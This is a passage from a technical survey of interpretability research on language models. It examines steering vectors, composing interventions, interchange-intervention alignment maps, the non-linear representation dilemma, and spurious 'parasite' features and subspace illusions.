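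Copying may have had a weak effect because the rest of the shuffled prompt kept its original activations, so later layers could read the wrong examples again. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results do not show how often this gap occurs. Even so, they show that successful steering at a site is poor evidence that a swap there would succeed.

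Adding a vector to an activation can still act like changing a variable. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They shifted the activation at a written state by the average difference between the bit's two values, leaving the text unchanged. If this edit changes the state, the model's next answer should be the result of applying the next move to the edited state. This happened in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits that changed the same number of dimensions. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the answer usually changed accordingly. Inserting an activation from a single real occurrence of the other state worked about as well, so the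 effect did not depend on averaging.

This limits what carries over from the autoencoder experiments to interchange tests. The logical point that low interaction is no substitute for an isolation test still applies, but the selectivity figures do not carry over because they come from features set to five times their highest natural value. At that strength, a feature may disturb concepts it would not affect at a natural value, and the final-layer probes may be less reliable on such unusual activations. *RAVEL* provides evidence from ordinary swaps that autoencoder features isolate poorly, but it measures different attributes in a different model.

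### Steering two attributes at once

Experiments on combined steering test whether two interventions still work when combined, usually by having a model write in a given language and style. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) added one vector for language and another for conciseness in four models, each at the layer where it worked best alone. The combination could produce short answers in the target language without further training, but it became less reliable at later layers, where the two vectors pointed in more similar directions.

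Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, tested 126 pairs of a language and a behaviour, such as formality or humour, in nine models. They steered at every layer, and let a small trained gate set the strength of each fixed direction d from the current activation:

strength = w · h + b

Only w and b are trainable. The scores below combine success on both attributes with a rating of whether the answer is still relevant, and failure on any of the three lowers the score.

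| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Asking for both attributes in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |

The last two steering methods use the same directions as the separately trained gates, so the gain comes from the strengths. A gate trained alone was never trained on activations that another intervention had altered. The corresponding problem in a swap is that later layers use the second block's value differently once the first block has changed. Joint training fixes this, but the pair is then no longer a held-out intervention. The result shows that interventions can be trained to work together, much as MDAS shows that a map can be trained to isolate. The trained gates also transferred to six languages that were not used to build them.

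To see how the vectors combined, Gurgurov and colleagues computed what they call an interference ratio in Llama-3.1-8B:

ratio = length of the summed interventions / sum of their separate lengths

The ratio of the summed vector's length to the total of the individual vectors' lengths was 0.736 with constant strengths, 0.765 with separate gates and 0.793 with joint training. The researchers interpreted the increase as less cancellation between the interventions. However, two vectors at right angles do not cancel at all, and their ratio is 0.71 if they are equally long and 0.79 if one is three times as long as the other. The increase could therefore have come entirely from one gate becoming stronger relative to the other. The ratio also does not measure how well the behaviours combine.

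Combined steering also impaired unrelated abilities. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering and 62.3% with one constant-strength vector, but only 41.6% with two. Jointly trained gates kept the average at 63.9%. Testing each intervention in isolation would have missed most of the drop caused by the constant-strength pair.

### When the task combines the variables

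A model can write concisely in German without computing anything from conciseness and German together, but other tasks require such a combination. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used prompts that say an event runs from month A to month B, and that this is as long as the time from month C to some other month. To name that other month, the model has to work out the interval B − A and add it to C. If A, B and C are January, March and May, the answer is July.

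They ran Llama-3.1-8B on every combination of months and split the activation at the last token into an average, a term for each month alone, a term for each pair and a term for all three. The term for A and B is

h_AB = (average over C) − (overall average) − h_A − h_B

so it contains whatever the two months contribute jointly beyond their separate contributions. In the middle layers this term was organised by the interval B − A. Subtracting it at around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy. From layer 18, the three-month term took over, and it was organised by the answer. Changing the A–B term to match a longer interval moved the answer by the corresponding number of months, and A–B terms taken from a similar task about hours worked in the prompts about months.

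The terms for the other two pairs were just as neatly organised by their differences, but subtracting them had little effect, so structure in the activations did not reliably show what the model used. From layer 18 on, keeping only the average and the three-month term gave better accuracy than the intact model, perhaps because the unused terms interfere with the final layers.

Separate blocks for A and B may therefore not be enough for a joint-intervention test. If a researcher replaces both months' individual terms at layer 16 but leaves the A–B term in the remainder, the network still holds the base's interval and will probably give the base's answer. Including a variable for the interval in the high-level causal model avoids this problem, because the researcher can then look for a block that holds the interval.

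### The open question

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list composition among the field's unsolved problems. They ask when interventions on representations compose additively, and whether the geometry of the representations can predict failures. They also note that the answer varies with the type of intervention. Weight changes that each teach a model a task can often be added together, but edits to individual facts do not combine well.

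Making features' directions closer to perpendicular is at best a partial solution. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) prove for a simplified linear model that this lowers an upper bound on the error after changing one feature. They then trained an autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping directions, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around it, and swapped features that represent first names in mathematical word problems. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers, compared with 62.2% without the penalty, and accuracy on the problems stayed about the same. The improvement was mostly in producing the intended change. Two measures of unintended change improved only slightly at the strongest penalty and mostly worsened at weaker ones. The stable accuracy is weak evidence of isolation, because a character's name should not affect the arithmetic.

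Gurgurov and colleagues combined steering directions that were already nearly at right angles to each other, yet the combination scored 49.6 with constant strengths and 82.5 with jointly trained gates. Angles at one layer don't measure how strongly each intervention acts or what later layers compute from the result. Until a theory covers both, the only way to find out whether two interventions compose is to apply them together.

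## How an expressive map can fit the behaviour alone

A network can give the right answer after a swap because of the alignment map rather than anything the network computes. Each swap uses the map twice, first to find the coordinates and then to return to neuron values, and an expressive map can do a lot of computation in these steps. Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible function may serve as the alignment map, then for nearly any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task, some map aligns the two perfectly.

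### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs five assumptions.

| Assumption | What the proof uses it for | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | Leaves unused hidden states for the map to draw on | Networks that take arbitrary real numbers |
| Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer | Lets the map identify the input from the hidden state | Layers that discard information |
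| At every layer, each possible output has a hidden state that leads to it | Supplies a hidden state for any answer the algorithm requires | Language models with tokens they can never output |
| The network has a coordinate for each variable, in the right order, and a spare one in each layer | Gives each variable a block and leaves a remainder | Very small networks |
| The network solves the task | Makes runs without a swap agree with the algorithm | Untrained networks |

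Most of these conditions are plausible for language models. Text satisfies the first because there are only countably many finite strings. For the second, Sutter and colleagues prove that, with exact arithmetic, a transformer with random initial weights gives different inputs different hidden states with probability 1. They also tested a small trained network on 1,280,000 inputs and found no two matching hidden states in any of ten repetitions.

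The assumptions require only that the network preserve its input and produce the right outputs, not that it compute the algorithm's intermediate variables.

### Building the map

For example, the two-neuron "and" network from the first section adds its two neurons and outputs "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. A different algorithm for the same task has one intermediate variable, D, which is true when the two inputs differ. It outputs "true" if at least one input is true and D is false. Unlike this algorithm, the network has no step that compares the inputs.

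The hidden layer has two coordinates, so D gets one and the other is the remainder. We number the four inputs 1 to 4 and let φ map the hidden state of input k to (k, k), so each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. Copying D from source j into base i gives (j, i), for which the algorithm requires the following outputs.

| Base input | Source [0,0] | Source [0,1] | Source [1,0] | Source [1,1] |
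|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0,0] | false | false | false | false |
| [0,1] | true | false | false | true |
| [1,0] | true | false | false | true |
| [1,1] | true | false | false | true |

In the four cells where base and source are the same input, φ⁻¹ returns the network's own hidden state, and the network already gives the right answer. The other twelve coordinate pairs correspond to no input, so we can choose where φ⁻¹ sends them. Five of them require "true", and we assign each of these a different point whose neuron values sum to more than 1.8. For example, base [0,1] with source [0,0] could go to the neuron values (1, 1). We assign the other seven to different unused points with sums below 1.8. We then match up the rest of the plane one to one, which gives an invertible map with an IIA of 100% for D.

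No linear map can fit this behaviour. Under a linear map, the source adds an amount g to the network's sum, where g([0,0]) = 0 and g([1,1]) = g([0,1]) + g([1,0]). When the base is [1,1], the output must be "true" for source [0,0] and "false" for sources [0,1] and [1,0], so g([0,1]) and g([1,0]) must both be negative. Their sum, g([1,1]), is then even lower, so the network outputs "false" for source [1,1], where the algorithm requires "true".

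The general proof follows the same steps at each layer:

1. Give each variable one coordinate and leave at least one coordinate as the remainder.
2. On the hidden states that the network can already reach, choose φ so that every coordinate has a different value for every state.
3. List the mixed states, which are the new coordinate vectors that swaps can produce by combining values from different inputs. Each one shows where every coordinate came from, and this determines the output the algorithm requires.
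4. Choose φ⁻¹ so that it sends each mixed state to a different unused hidden state from which the later layers give that output.
5. Extend φ to an invertible function on the whole space.

Step 4 never runs out of hidden states. If a hidden state makes one answer strictly the most likely, so does every hidden state close enough to it, because the later layers are continuous. Each answer therefore has uncountably many hidden states available, while there are only countably many mixed states.

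Here the map carries out the whole algorithm. In the "and" example, φ⁻¹ contains the values in the table, and the network computes only the final sum and threshold.

### Why joint interventions do not rule it out

The third step covers every combination of coordinate values, so it includes joint interventions. With two variables, a mixed state has the form (s₁, s₂, b), where s₁ and s₂ identify the two sources and b identifies the base. The map recovers all three inputs from this state and sends it to a hidden state that produces the algorithm's output for that joint intervention. The proof also covers interventions at several layers, because the remainder at each layer still carries the values of the earlier variables.

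An unrestricted map can get a perfect score on every intervention, single or joint. If it acts on the whole layer, it can also pass isolation tests, because the hidden state then identifies both the entity and the question in the prompt. No set of interchange interventions can rule out every such map.

Zaghw and colleagues point out that agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable, so their definition also requires each variable to be computable from its own block. The theorem's map meets this stricter requirement too, since the first coordinate of a mixed state determines the first variable. But that coordinate identifies the entire source input, so it also determines the value of every other variable on that input.

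### What single swaps leave open

Researchers train maps on a sample of interventions rather than building them from a complete list of mixed states. A sample of single swaps leaves out most mixed states. The following argument is based on the theorem's construction, not on experiments.

Suppose there are n inputs and three coordinates, two for the variables and one for the remainder. If every coordinate identifies its input, as in the proof, there are n³ possible coordinate vectors.

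| Intervention | Number of coordinate vectors | With n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | n | 100 |
| One variable | 2n(n − 1) | 19,800 |
| Both variables from one source | n(n − 1) | 9,900 |
| Both variables from different sources | n(n − 1)(n − 2) | 970,200 |

Even training on every possible single swap fixes the required output for only 2n² − n vectors. For 100 inputs, that is 19,900 out of 1,000,000, or about 2%. The training loss does not constrain the outputs for the other 98%, which depend on how the map generalises. If there were two possible answers and the map produced each half the time on those remaining vectors, the joint score over all combinations would be about 51%, despite a perfect score on single swaps.

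A trained map will not behave quite like this, because neural networks tend to treat similar inputs similarly. It could extend the right pattern to new combinations, or do worse than chance by consistently extending a wrong one. But single-swap training does not favour the algorithm's answer unless the right pattern is a natural one for that map and network.

The count is much smaller for a map whose blocks hold only their variables. If each variable is either true or false, a block has two possible values instead of 100. Each base then has only four combinations, which makes 400 in total. Single swaps cover 300 of them, leaving the 100 where both variables change. When blocks carry less information about their sources, single swaps leave fewer combinations uncovered, so a map that isolates its variables well is more likely to pass a joint test. It can still fail, as the network with backup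 copies in the previous section showed.

The argument holds only if there is a remainder, because without one, single swaps already produce all n² coordinate vectors. Joint swaps must also be held out of training, because training the map on them would directly reward the right answers.

### Forcing an answer

A similar argument applies to isolation, though it is also reasoning rather than a result. Suppose a researcher trains an expressive map only on prompts about continents, and makes the swap at the last token of "Paris is in the continent of". With Tokyo as the source, the loss is low whenever the network outputs "Asia". Many hidden states at that point lead to "Asia", and φ⁻¹ only has to return one of them. The map can therefore achieve a low loss without finding anything that represents the continent of Paris.

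The researcher now applies the same swap to "People in Paris speak", which should still give "French". The map may return another state that leads to "Asia" or to something unrelated, because training did not require it to preserve the language. Either result fails the isolation test.

Linear maps can have this problem too. Near the end of the network, the last token may hold a nearly finished answer, and a linear block could copy "the next word is Asia" from a source prompt about continents. But a linear map is less able to construct a new state that produces the answer. Muratore and Mathis use linear maps because of their concern about what a non-linear success would show, and also because the size of a linear edit is comparable with the displacements that interchange interventions normally cause, so an unusually large edit is easy to notice.

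At the last token, an expressive map could pass both the cause and isolation tests without separating continent from language, even if its training data includes isolation prompts. The hidden state there also holds the question, so the map could detect whether the prompt is about the continent, force an answer if it is, and otherwise leave the state alone. The hypernetwork of Sun and colleagues learned this kind of shortcut when it had access to the question.

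### Why the token matters

The map cannot use this shortcut if the swap takes place before the question appears. In "Paris is on the continent of", an example prompt that Arad and colleagues use, the city comes first, so the vector at "Paris" is the same whichever attribute the prompt asks for. For a given source vector, a map that acts only on the vector at "Paris" must therefore make the same edit for every question.

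This makes the task much harder for a map that works by forcing answers. After a continent swap from Tokyo, a single vector must lead the network to all of these answers:

| Rest of the prompt | Required answer |
|---|---|
| asks for the continent | Asia |
| asks for the country | France |
| asks for the language | French |

The map could use a different hidden state for each row at the last token, but at the city token a single hidden state has to work for all three rows. With *RAVEL*'s full set of city attributes, it has to work for six.

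Two of the theorem's assumptions do not carry over to the entity token. The vector at "Paris" cannot identify the whole input, because prompts that differ only after that token share the same vector. The third assumption guarantees that a hidden state exists for each separate answer, not that one vector gives a required combination of answers to several questions. The theorem also concerns maps that act on all the tokens of a layer together, so it does not guarantee a perfect map at the entity token.

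An expressive map could still pass the tests there. For every combination of answers, there might be a vector that makes the network give those answers, even if no real prompt produces that vector, and the map could learn to find these vectors. Passing would then show that the later layers can respond to the attributes independently, but not that the network normally stores them separately at that token.

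Prompts with solved examples remove this protection because they reveal the question before the city appears. An isolation test of an expressive map is therefore most informative when the prompts contain no solved examples, name the entity first, and include at least some questions that were not in the training set.

### Random networks that appear to implement an algorithm

Sutter and colleagues tested whether expressive maps can use this freedom in practice. They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, (w = x) = (y = z), with three-layer networks of 16 neurons. Their non-linear maps were reversible residual networks with up to ten layers.

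On trained networks, rotations gave the same pattern as the original DAS experiments, with much lower IIA at the third layer. This made the two equalities seem easiest to find early in the network, but with the more powerful non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer.

Even on randomly initialised networks, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs for the algorithm with a variable for each equality. As the networks trained, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

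The theorem does not apply to these random networks because they do not solve the task, but its construction could still work for most pairs of base and source inputs. A single swap has n² possible pairs, and only the n pairs where both are the same input require the network's own unmodified hidden state. With 100 inputs, a network that answers every one wrongly could still reach an IIA of 99%.

According to the appendix, a third of the training examples swapped the left equality, a third swapped the right one, and a third swapped both. The test data had the same structure, and the published scores pool all three kinds. So the high scores do not show that a map trained only on single swaps generalises to joint ones.

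The joint swaps may not test composition. The 80% result used a block of eight coordinates for each equality. The two blocks fill the 16-neuron layer, so joint swaps add nothing to single ones. The same is true of the DAS experiment with that block size. A stricter test would use smaller blocks, train only on single swaps, and report the joint score separately.

A second task gives clearer evidence that expressive maps can hide real differences. The networks had to compute a formula with three equalities, a, b and c, which two algorithms can evaluate in different ways:

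(a and b) or (b and c) = b and (a or c)

One algorithm has variables for "a and b" and "b and c", and the other has variables for b and for "a or c". Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to encode one algorithm's variables in the second layer, so they knew which algorithm the training had built in. The table gives the approximate IIA at that layer.

| Algorithm built into the network | Linear map, same algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Non-linear map, other algorithm |
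|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | 100% | 75% | almost as high as for the built-in algorithm |
| b and (a or c) | 100% | 65% | 100% |

The linear map favoured the right algorithm in both cases. The non-linear map showed almost no difference between the algorithms. A third of the training examples again swapped both variables, so training on joint swaps was not enough to restore the difference.

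Several hypotheses can fit even when the map is not expressive. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on Boolean functions and enumerated the possible explanations. In one example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computed whether its two inputs differ. They tested only two algorithms and aligned variables with subsets of neurons, without rotating the space first. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, each at several places in the network. *Parasite Features*, a later paper by Sutter and colleagues, concerns spurious features that pass with linear maps. But the ambiguity is much worse with a broader class of maps.

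### Language models and unseen names

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. The prompts introduced two people, as in "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has only one variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second, so the experiment contains no joint interventions.

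The two larger models learned the task and the two smaller ones did not. Yet non-linear maps reached near-perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Linear maps reached near-perfect IIA only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

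The result did not hold in every case. When the researchers checked five versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random seed, they could not find an alignment for one version even with a complex map. They suspect that they trained that map poorly.

In the main experiment, the training and test data shared no sentences but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for each, the results changed sharply.

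| Model with 410 million parameters | Non-linear map, unseen names | Linear map, unseen names |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised | No alignment found | No alignment found |
| Fully trained | Perfect IIA | Fairly high IIA |

On the random model, the map apparently learned which hidden states produce particular names. An untrained model gives each name an arbitrary vector, so learning to output "Juana" helps little with a new name. The trained model already has a general way to output one of the names in the prompt, which the map can use.

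This is the best evidence that a held-out test can expose an expressive map, but it covers only one model at one layer. The test uses new entities, as *RAVEL*'s entity split does, and does not measure isolation or composition.

New inputs do not always expose such a map. The objects in the hierarchical equality task were random vectors, so almost all the test inputs were new, yet the non-linear map still exceeded 80% on random networks. The map plausibly learned to compare vectors in general, since an untrained network preserves enough about its input to make this possible. The vectors for names are arbitrary, so there is no such general rule for the map to learn.

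The same experiments show that a map may exist but be impossible to learn in practice. For a third algorithm, which stores a copy of w, IIA stayed at around 50% even with the non-linear map. When Sutter and colleagues reduced the training set to 1,000 interventions, the map fitted more than 99% of them. With 1,280,000 interventions, its accuracy never exceeded 55%, even on the training data. The map could memorise a small set of cases but probably lacked the capacity for a function as complicated as the one in the proof.

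### Few direct tests

Very few experiments directly test expressive maps for isolation or composition. The two tasks with several variables come closest to testing composition, but they include joint swaps in training and do not report them separately. No published experiment appears to train an expressive map on single swaps alone and then measure its accuracy on joint swaps with a remainder.

The main evidence on isolation comes from the two non-linear methods in the competition that Arad and colleagues organised. These methods improved on DAS, which suggests that non-linear maps do not always fail isolation tests. But the training data included isolation prompts, so the result does not show how a non-linear map trained only on the target attribute would behave.

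The claim that expressive maps tend to fail these checks rests mostly on the arguments about unconstrained states and forced answers. The experiment on unseen names supports it indirectly. The claim applies most clearly to maps that were never trained on the kind of intervention used in the test.

### Generalisation as the answer to the theorem

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but dispute what follows from it. They compare it to an older problem in philosophy, raised by Hilary Putnam and others, who argued that nearly every physical system implements nearly every computation if any mapping from physical to computational states is allowed. Later philosophers hoped to avoid this by requiring the mapping to preserve causes and effects between separate parts. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough, because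 its map preserves the effects of interventions.

They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. The map gives control over the network because it specifies how to produce every output the algorithm predicts. The interventions are also modular, so changing one variable leaves the others unchanged. This would probably be enough for someone who only wanted to control a fixed network on a fixed set of inputs.

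But this does not make the algorithm a good explanation, because an explanation is useful to the extent that it predicts behaviour outside the cases used to find it. Researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour and usually want to know what it will do in other cases, including after further training. The task may also be open-ended.

Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two facial expressions match, and whether the two pairs have the same relation. If the child uses a general algorithm with a variable for whether each pair matches, it should also work on pairs of arrows once the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the supposed variable represented sameness only within a limited domain, or did not represent it at all.

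For the same reason, the choice of map matters even if every map gives some form of control. The algorithm extends to new inputs only if the network assigns them the right values of the algorithm's variables. A map built from a list gives no reason to expect this, because its blocks have little to do with how the network processes inputs. A block that the network itself uses gives more reason to expect it. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

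The 2025 paper does not conclude that every map should be linear. Small recurrent networks can store a sequence by encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. A linear map cannot properly separate information stored this way. The paper reports no known case of a causal variable shown to have a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but it leaves open that such cases might exist. Banning expressive maps would make such variables impossible to find.

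The reply fits the experiment on unseen names well, since the map generalised on the trained model and failed on the random one. It is less decisive for hierarchical equality, where a map on a random network also generalised to new objects, because the map itself could have supplied a general rule. Success on new inputs therefore does not by itself show that the rule belongs to the network, and the kind of generalisation matters.

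The same argument applies to new interventions as well as new inputs. If a block holds a variable that the network uses, swapping that block should still work when another variable is changed too, or when the question in the prompt is about something else. There is no reason to expect a map fitted only to single swaps on one question to pass either test, even if it handles new entities well.

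## Spurious features that pass with linear maps

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that spurious features can pass even when only linear maps are allowed, a precaution that the theorem for unrestricted maps might suggest. A linear map can link a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. A swap then changes the answer as the high-level causal model predicts, although the network never connects the two directions. They call the combination a parasite feature.

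### Linking gender to the verb

In their thought experiment, a language model writes "is" after "The key next to the counter" and "are" after "The keys next to the counter", so it presumably has a direction for whether the subject is singular or plural. They then add a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, with no outgoing connections. The model's behavior doesn't change, but a swap that combines the neuron with the number direction can make the subject's gender determine whether the model writes "is" or "are".

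Two coordinates are enough to show how, g for gender and n for number. Suppose the network writes "are" if n is above 0 and "is" otherwise. "The man" has (g, n) = (−1, −1) and "the woman" has (1, −1), since both are singular. A researcher uses this linear map and treats y₁ as the variable:

y₁ = g

y₂ = n − 1.5g

For "the man", y₁ is −1 and y₂ is 0.5. Copying y₁ from "the woman" sets g to 1 and keeps y₂ at 0.5, so n has to become 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The network then writes "are" after "The man next to the counter". The swap copies only gender, but it holds y₂ fixed, and y₂ mixes gender and number, so number changes too.

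A rotation has less freedom than a general linear map because it reads and writes along the same direction. With the direction halfway between g and n, the same swap shifts "the man" by (1, 1) to (0, 0), which is not quite enough. If g took the values −3 and 3 instead, the shift would be (3, 3) and n would reach 2. A rotation can therefore create a parasite when the gender signal is strong, while a general linear map can also create one from a weak signal by amplifying it.

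### The theorem's conditions

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite under three conditions:

1. A discriminative direction separates the two groups of inputs, with a margin on each side of zero.
2. A steering direction controls the output, so that any state beyond a threshold gives one answer and any state beyond the opposite threshold gives the other.
3. The inputs within each group lie close enough together along the discriminative direction.

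The third condition is needed because the map multiplies every difference along the discriminative direction, including differences within a group. The multiplier must be large enough to carry any state across the steering threshold when the source is from the other group. It must also be small enough that a source from the same group never does so. A suitable multiplier exists if

(room before the threshold) / (spread within a group) > (largest natural steering value + threshold) / (2 × margin)

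The two directions can be at right angles and have unrelated meanings. A second theorem covers rotations, which cannot amplify anything. It requires the margin itself to exceed the largest natural steering value plus the threshold, and it limits the spread within each group along both directions.

The proofs also assume that the network already solves the task. When base and source belong to the same group, the swap leaves the network's answer unchanged, so the result is correct only if the original answer was. The gender rule does not meet this assumption, because an intact model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter" and the rule requires "are". A researcher could reject the rule by checking it without any intervention. Parasites are more likely to mislead researchers when the hypothesis fits the network's ordinary behaviour.

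### Verb agreement and the carry

The experiments used a map that is only slightly more expressive than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation vector, applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. The swap replaces the first coordinate.

In the first experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained this map on Pythia-1B to make masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They swapped at the subject's last token, training on 400 pairs of sentences and testing on 50 others. The map had a strong effect, greatest at layer 4, and outperformed a rotation. In Qwen2-1.5B, it multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 at its best layer, compared with about 8 for the rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both maps multiplied the odds by about 12. Rotations may therefore have found parasites in that model, though Sutter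 and colleagues do not settle on an explanation.

The second experiment tested a hypothesis that a researcher might seriously propose. It comes from the arithmetic task in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which includes two-digit addition. The causal model adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and has a carry variable that is true when the ones digits sum to more than 9. For example, "The sum of 27 and 64 is" has a carry, and the answer is 91. Replacing its carry value with the one from "The sum of 18 and 11 is", where the carry is false, should change the answer to 81.

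Llama-3.1-8B adds such numbers almost perfectly, but rotations had failed to find its carry variable. The slightly larger class of linear maps succeeded after training on 34,400 pairs, with the best result at layer 20. Judged by IIA alone, these maps would seem to have found a variable that rotations were too restrictive to find.

### Evidence that the carry is a parasite

To see what the map had learned, Sutter and colleagues moved a randomly chosen test prompt to each point on a grid in the two-dimensional subspace and plotted the change in its answer. Prompts with a carry and prompts without one formed two clusters along one diagonal. Both clusters lay in a region where moving a prompt into it left the answer unchanged. The regions that raised or lowered the answer by 10 were at opposite ends of the other diagonal.

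If the network used this subspace to represent the carry, moving a prompt without a carry to the cluster of prompts with one should have added 10, but it added nothing. The swap worked only because it moved prompts off the line between the clusters. The plot for gender and verbs had the same structure. The control was the same kind of map trained on ordinary agreement between a subject's number and its verb. There, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

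They also removed the two dimensions from Llama's activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. A carry occurs for 45 of the 100 pairs of ones digits, so a network that needed this subspace to decide whether to carry should have made many more errors. Sutter and colleagues caution that later layers can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so a small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the network does not need the subspace.

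In a different control, described in an appendix, the map was retrained so that the carry would change the answer by a number other than 10. It succeeded for every number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition adds 3 whenever there is a carry, so the map can fit false hypotheses, and its success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama adds 10 in this way. This control doesn't prove by itself that the original feature is spurious, because the map could fit a true hypothesis too. The plot of outputs is more direct evidence that the feature is spurious.

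In sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", another parasite makes the noun's topic control whether Llama describes the sentiment as positive or negative. Swapping the topic between entertainment and food multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37 on nouns and adjectives that were not in the training data, so testing on new words did not expose the parasite. The map needs only a general direction for topic and another for sentiment, and both can work for unfamiliar words.

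None of this rules out a carry variable elsewhere in Llama, or one that the network represents in a non-linear way.

### What isolation and joint tests would probably show

Sutter and colleagues did not run isolation or joint-intervention tests on these features, so the likely results are a matter of inference.

The carry parasite could well pass an isolation test. Under the causal model, changing the carry should not affect the ones digit, and a shift of exactly 10 does not affect it. Isolation measures how selective an intervention is, and a pathway can be selective even if the network never uses it. The test would detect the other nine versions, since adding or subtracting any number from 1 to 9 changes the ones digit, but it would miss the shift of 10, which is the only version that matches the hypothesis.

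The gender parasite is easier to catch if its steering direction affects more than verbs. Suppose the prompt is "The man hurt" and the next word is a reflexive pronoun. If gender also determines the pronoun in the causal model, the model predicts "herself" after a swap from "the woman". If the map uses the network's general direction for number, the network may write "themselves" and the parasite would fail the test, but it would still pass if the direction affected only verbs.

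A joint test might not expose the carry parasite either, because a parasite that adds or subtracts a fixed amount can compose perfectly with a block that does the same. Suppose a second block holds the sum of the tens digits, and a researcher fills it from "The sum of 35 and 22 is" while taking the carry from 18 + 11. The base is still 27 + 64. The causal model predicts 51, with a tens digit of 5 because there is no carry, and a ones digit of 1. If the tens block works, it changes the answer from 91 to 61, because the base's carry still applies. The parasite then subtracts 10, which also gives 51.

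It is more likely to fail when the output depends on a threshold. In the gender example, the swap raises n by 3, which is enough for any natural singular subject. If a second swap had already lowered n to −4, adding 3 would give −1, and the network would still output "is". The theorem's conditions cover only states that the network reaches on its own inputs, so they don't guarantee success after another intervention.

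### The dispute over subspace illusions

Researchers had already argued over a similar kind of feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can work by combining a disconnected direction, which differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant direction, which can affect the output but barely varies between inputs.

Their smallest example is a network that outputs its input x. Its three hidden neurons have the values x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The signal passes through neuron 3, while neuron 1 is disconnected and neuron 2 is dormant. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, a swap along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping neuron 3 gives the same output.

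Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found that it uses a signal for whether the repeated name was introduced first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for this signal in the residual stream, the main activation vector to which every layer adds its output. They also used DAS to find one inside the feed-forward part of layer 8, which seemed to contribute little to the task. That part has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions form a null space, in which changes cannot affect the output.

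The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A figure above 100% means that the swap reversed the preference on average. For the residual stream, the null space is the part that has no direct effect on the three main attention heads that read the signal.

| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward part | 46.7% | 4.2% |
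| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons in the feed-forward part | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The effect of the feed-forward direction depended mostly on a part that cannot influence the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues regard this direction as an illusion and the residual stream direction as genuine. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the feed-forward weights with random numbers, which suggests the effect has little to do with what that layer learned. They expect similar directions in any feed-forward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

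Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that nothing keeps natural activations out of the null space of later layers, so a faithful direction can have a large component there. In the three-neuron network, even the direction of neuron 3 fails the null-space test. Removing its null-space component reduces the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, which leaves only 20% of the effect.

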